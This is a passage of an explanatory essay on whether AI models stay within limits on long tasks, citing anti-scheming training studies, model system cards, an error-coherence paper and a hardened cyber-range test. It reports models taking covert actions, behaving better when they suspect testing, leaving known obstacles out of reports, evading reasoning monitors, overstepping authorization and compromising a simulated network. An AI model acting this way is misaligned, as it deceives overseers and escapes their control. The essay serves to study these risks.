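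An earlier experiment isolated the effect of training by comparing the same models before and after it. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Bronson Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI taught two OpenAI models to reason about rules against covert misconduct before acting. Covert actions by one of them, o3, fell from 13 per cent of test cases to 0.4 per cent. But some of this improvement depended on the models suspecting that they were being tested. After training, they mentioned more often that they might be in a test, and they misbehaved more when the researchers altered their reasoning to make them less aware of this.

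Later versions of Astra show that a new model does not automatically keep its predecessor's restraint. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization", as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes the company. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November instead. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted in the blogger thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of such behaviour. However, it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports and showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitoring of its reasoning.

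thezvi argues that equal scores mean developers are losing ground, since he expects the tests to become more misleading and the challenges harder. The first half of his argument has good support in the figures on test awareness. If he is right, a developer would need steadily better scores just to be confident that conduct had not got worse.

### Whether larger models wander more

Restraint over a long task also depends on coherence. A clerk who always rounds figures in his own favour has a consistent aim, which an auditor can learn to look for. A tired clerk can ruin the accounts without any such aim, by making mistakes in every direction.

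*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), by Alexander Hägele and colleagues, examined whether AI models make consistent or unpredictable errors. The researchers had models attempt the same tasks many times and divided their errors into bias, which repeats across attempts, and variance, which differs between them. They defined incoherence as the share of total error that comes from variance.

Hägele and colleagues found that, on every task they measured, AI models' errors became more incoherent the longer the models spent reasoning or acting. Larger models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy tasks, but no more coherent or somewhat less so on hard tasks. The researchers concluded that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

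The definition makes this sound worse than it is, because a share can rise while errors become rarer. Suppose a question has two possible answers and a model gets it wrong a fraction p of the time. Measured by squared error, bias contributes p² and variance p(1 − p), which add up to p, so incoherence is

p(1 − p)/p = 1 − p

A model that is wrong nine times in ten has an incoherence of 10 per cent, while one that is wrong once in ten has an incoherence of 90 per cent, even though their answers vary by the same amount and the second model is far more reliable. The tasks also mostly tested whether models got things right rather than whether they respected limits, and the models are now old.

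The finding about long tasks is still relevant to restraint because companies now leave agents to work alone for hours. Users can reduce scattered errors in a task like adding numbers by running a model several times and taking the most common answer, but this can't undo an email that an agent has already sent.

### Fewer lapses, more harm

A falling rate of lapses can go with rising harm. The expected harm in a year is

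number of tasks × lapses per task × average harm per lapse

Suppose a company gives an old model a million tasks a year. The model oversteps once in 1,000 tasks, and each lapse costs £100 on average, so the yearly harm is £100,000. A new model oversteps half as often, but it can do more and has access to more of the company's systems, so each lapse costs £500. The harm rises to £250,000. The new model is also so useful that the company triples the number of tasks, and the harm reaches £750,000. To keep the yearly harm at £100,000, the company would need a model that oversteps only once in 15,000 tasks.

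For a catastrophe that can happen only once, the last term in the formula is the chance that a given lapse causes it. If that chance more than doubles while the lapse rate halves, people are in more danger than before.

Researchers have measured lapse rates, but nobody has measured the harm an average lapse does. Capability tests give some idea of how bad the worst lapses could be. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a simulated company network that AISI built with strong defences and no deliberate weakness. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra each took control of its most sensitive part in every run they completed, while Sol failed every time. A successful run typically cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. The models had their safeguards switched off, no human defenders were watching, and a set-up mistake gave the models a better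 starting position than AISI intended, so a well-guarded company would be harder to break into. Even so, either Astra model could do damage in a lapse that Sol could not.

The harm from each lapse need not rise as fast as capability, because people can limit what a model can reach. OpenAI now monitors all of Astra's work that involves tools such as a web browser, and can stop a task partway. A more competent model may also make fewer careless mistakes. In the simulated office work, Sol did something destructive in 2.9 per cent of cases and Astra in none.

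But people also tend to trust a better model with more responsibility. Anthropic judged Claude Mythos Preview to be both the best-behaved model it had trained and the one whose misconduct posed the greatest risk. It compared the model to a skilled mountain guide, whom clients hire for more dangerous climbs.
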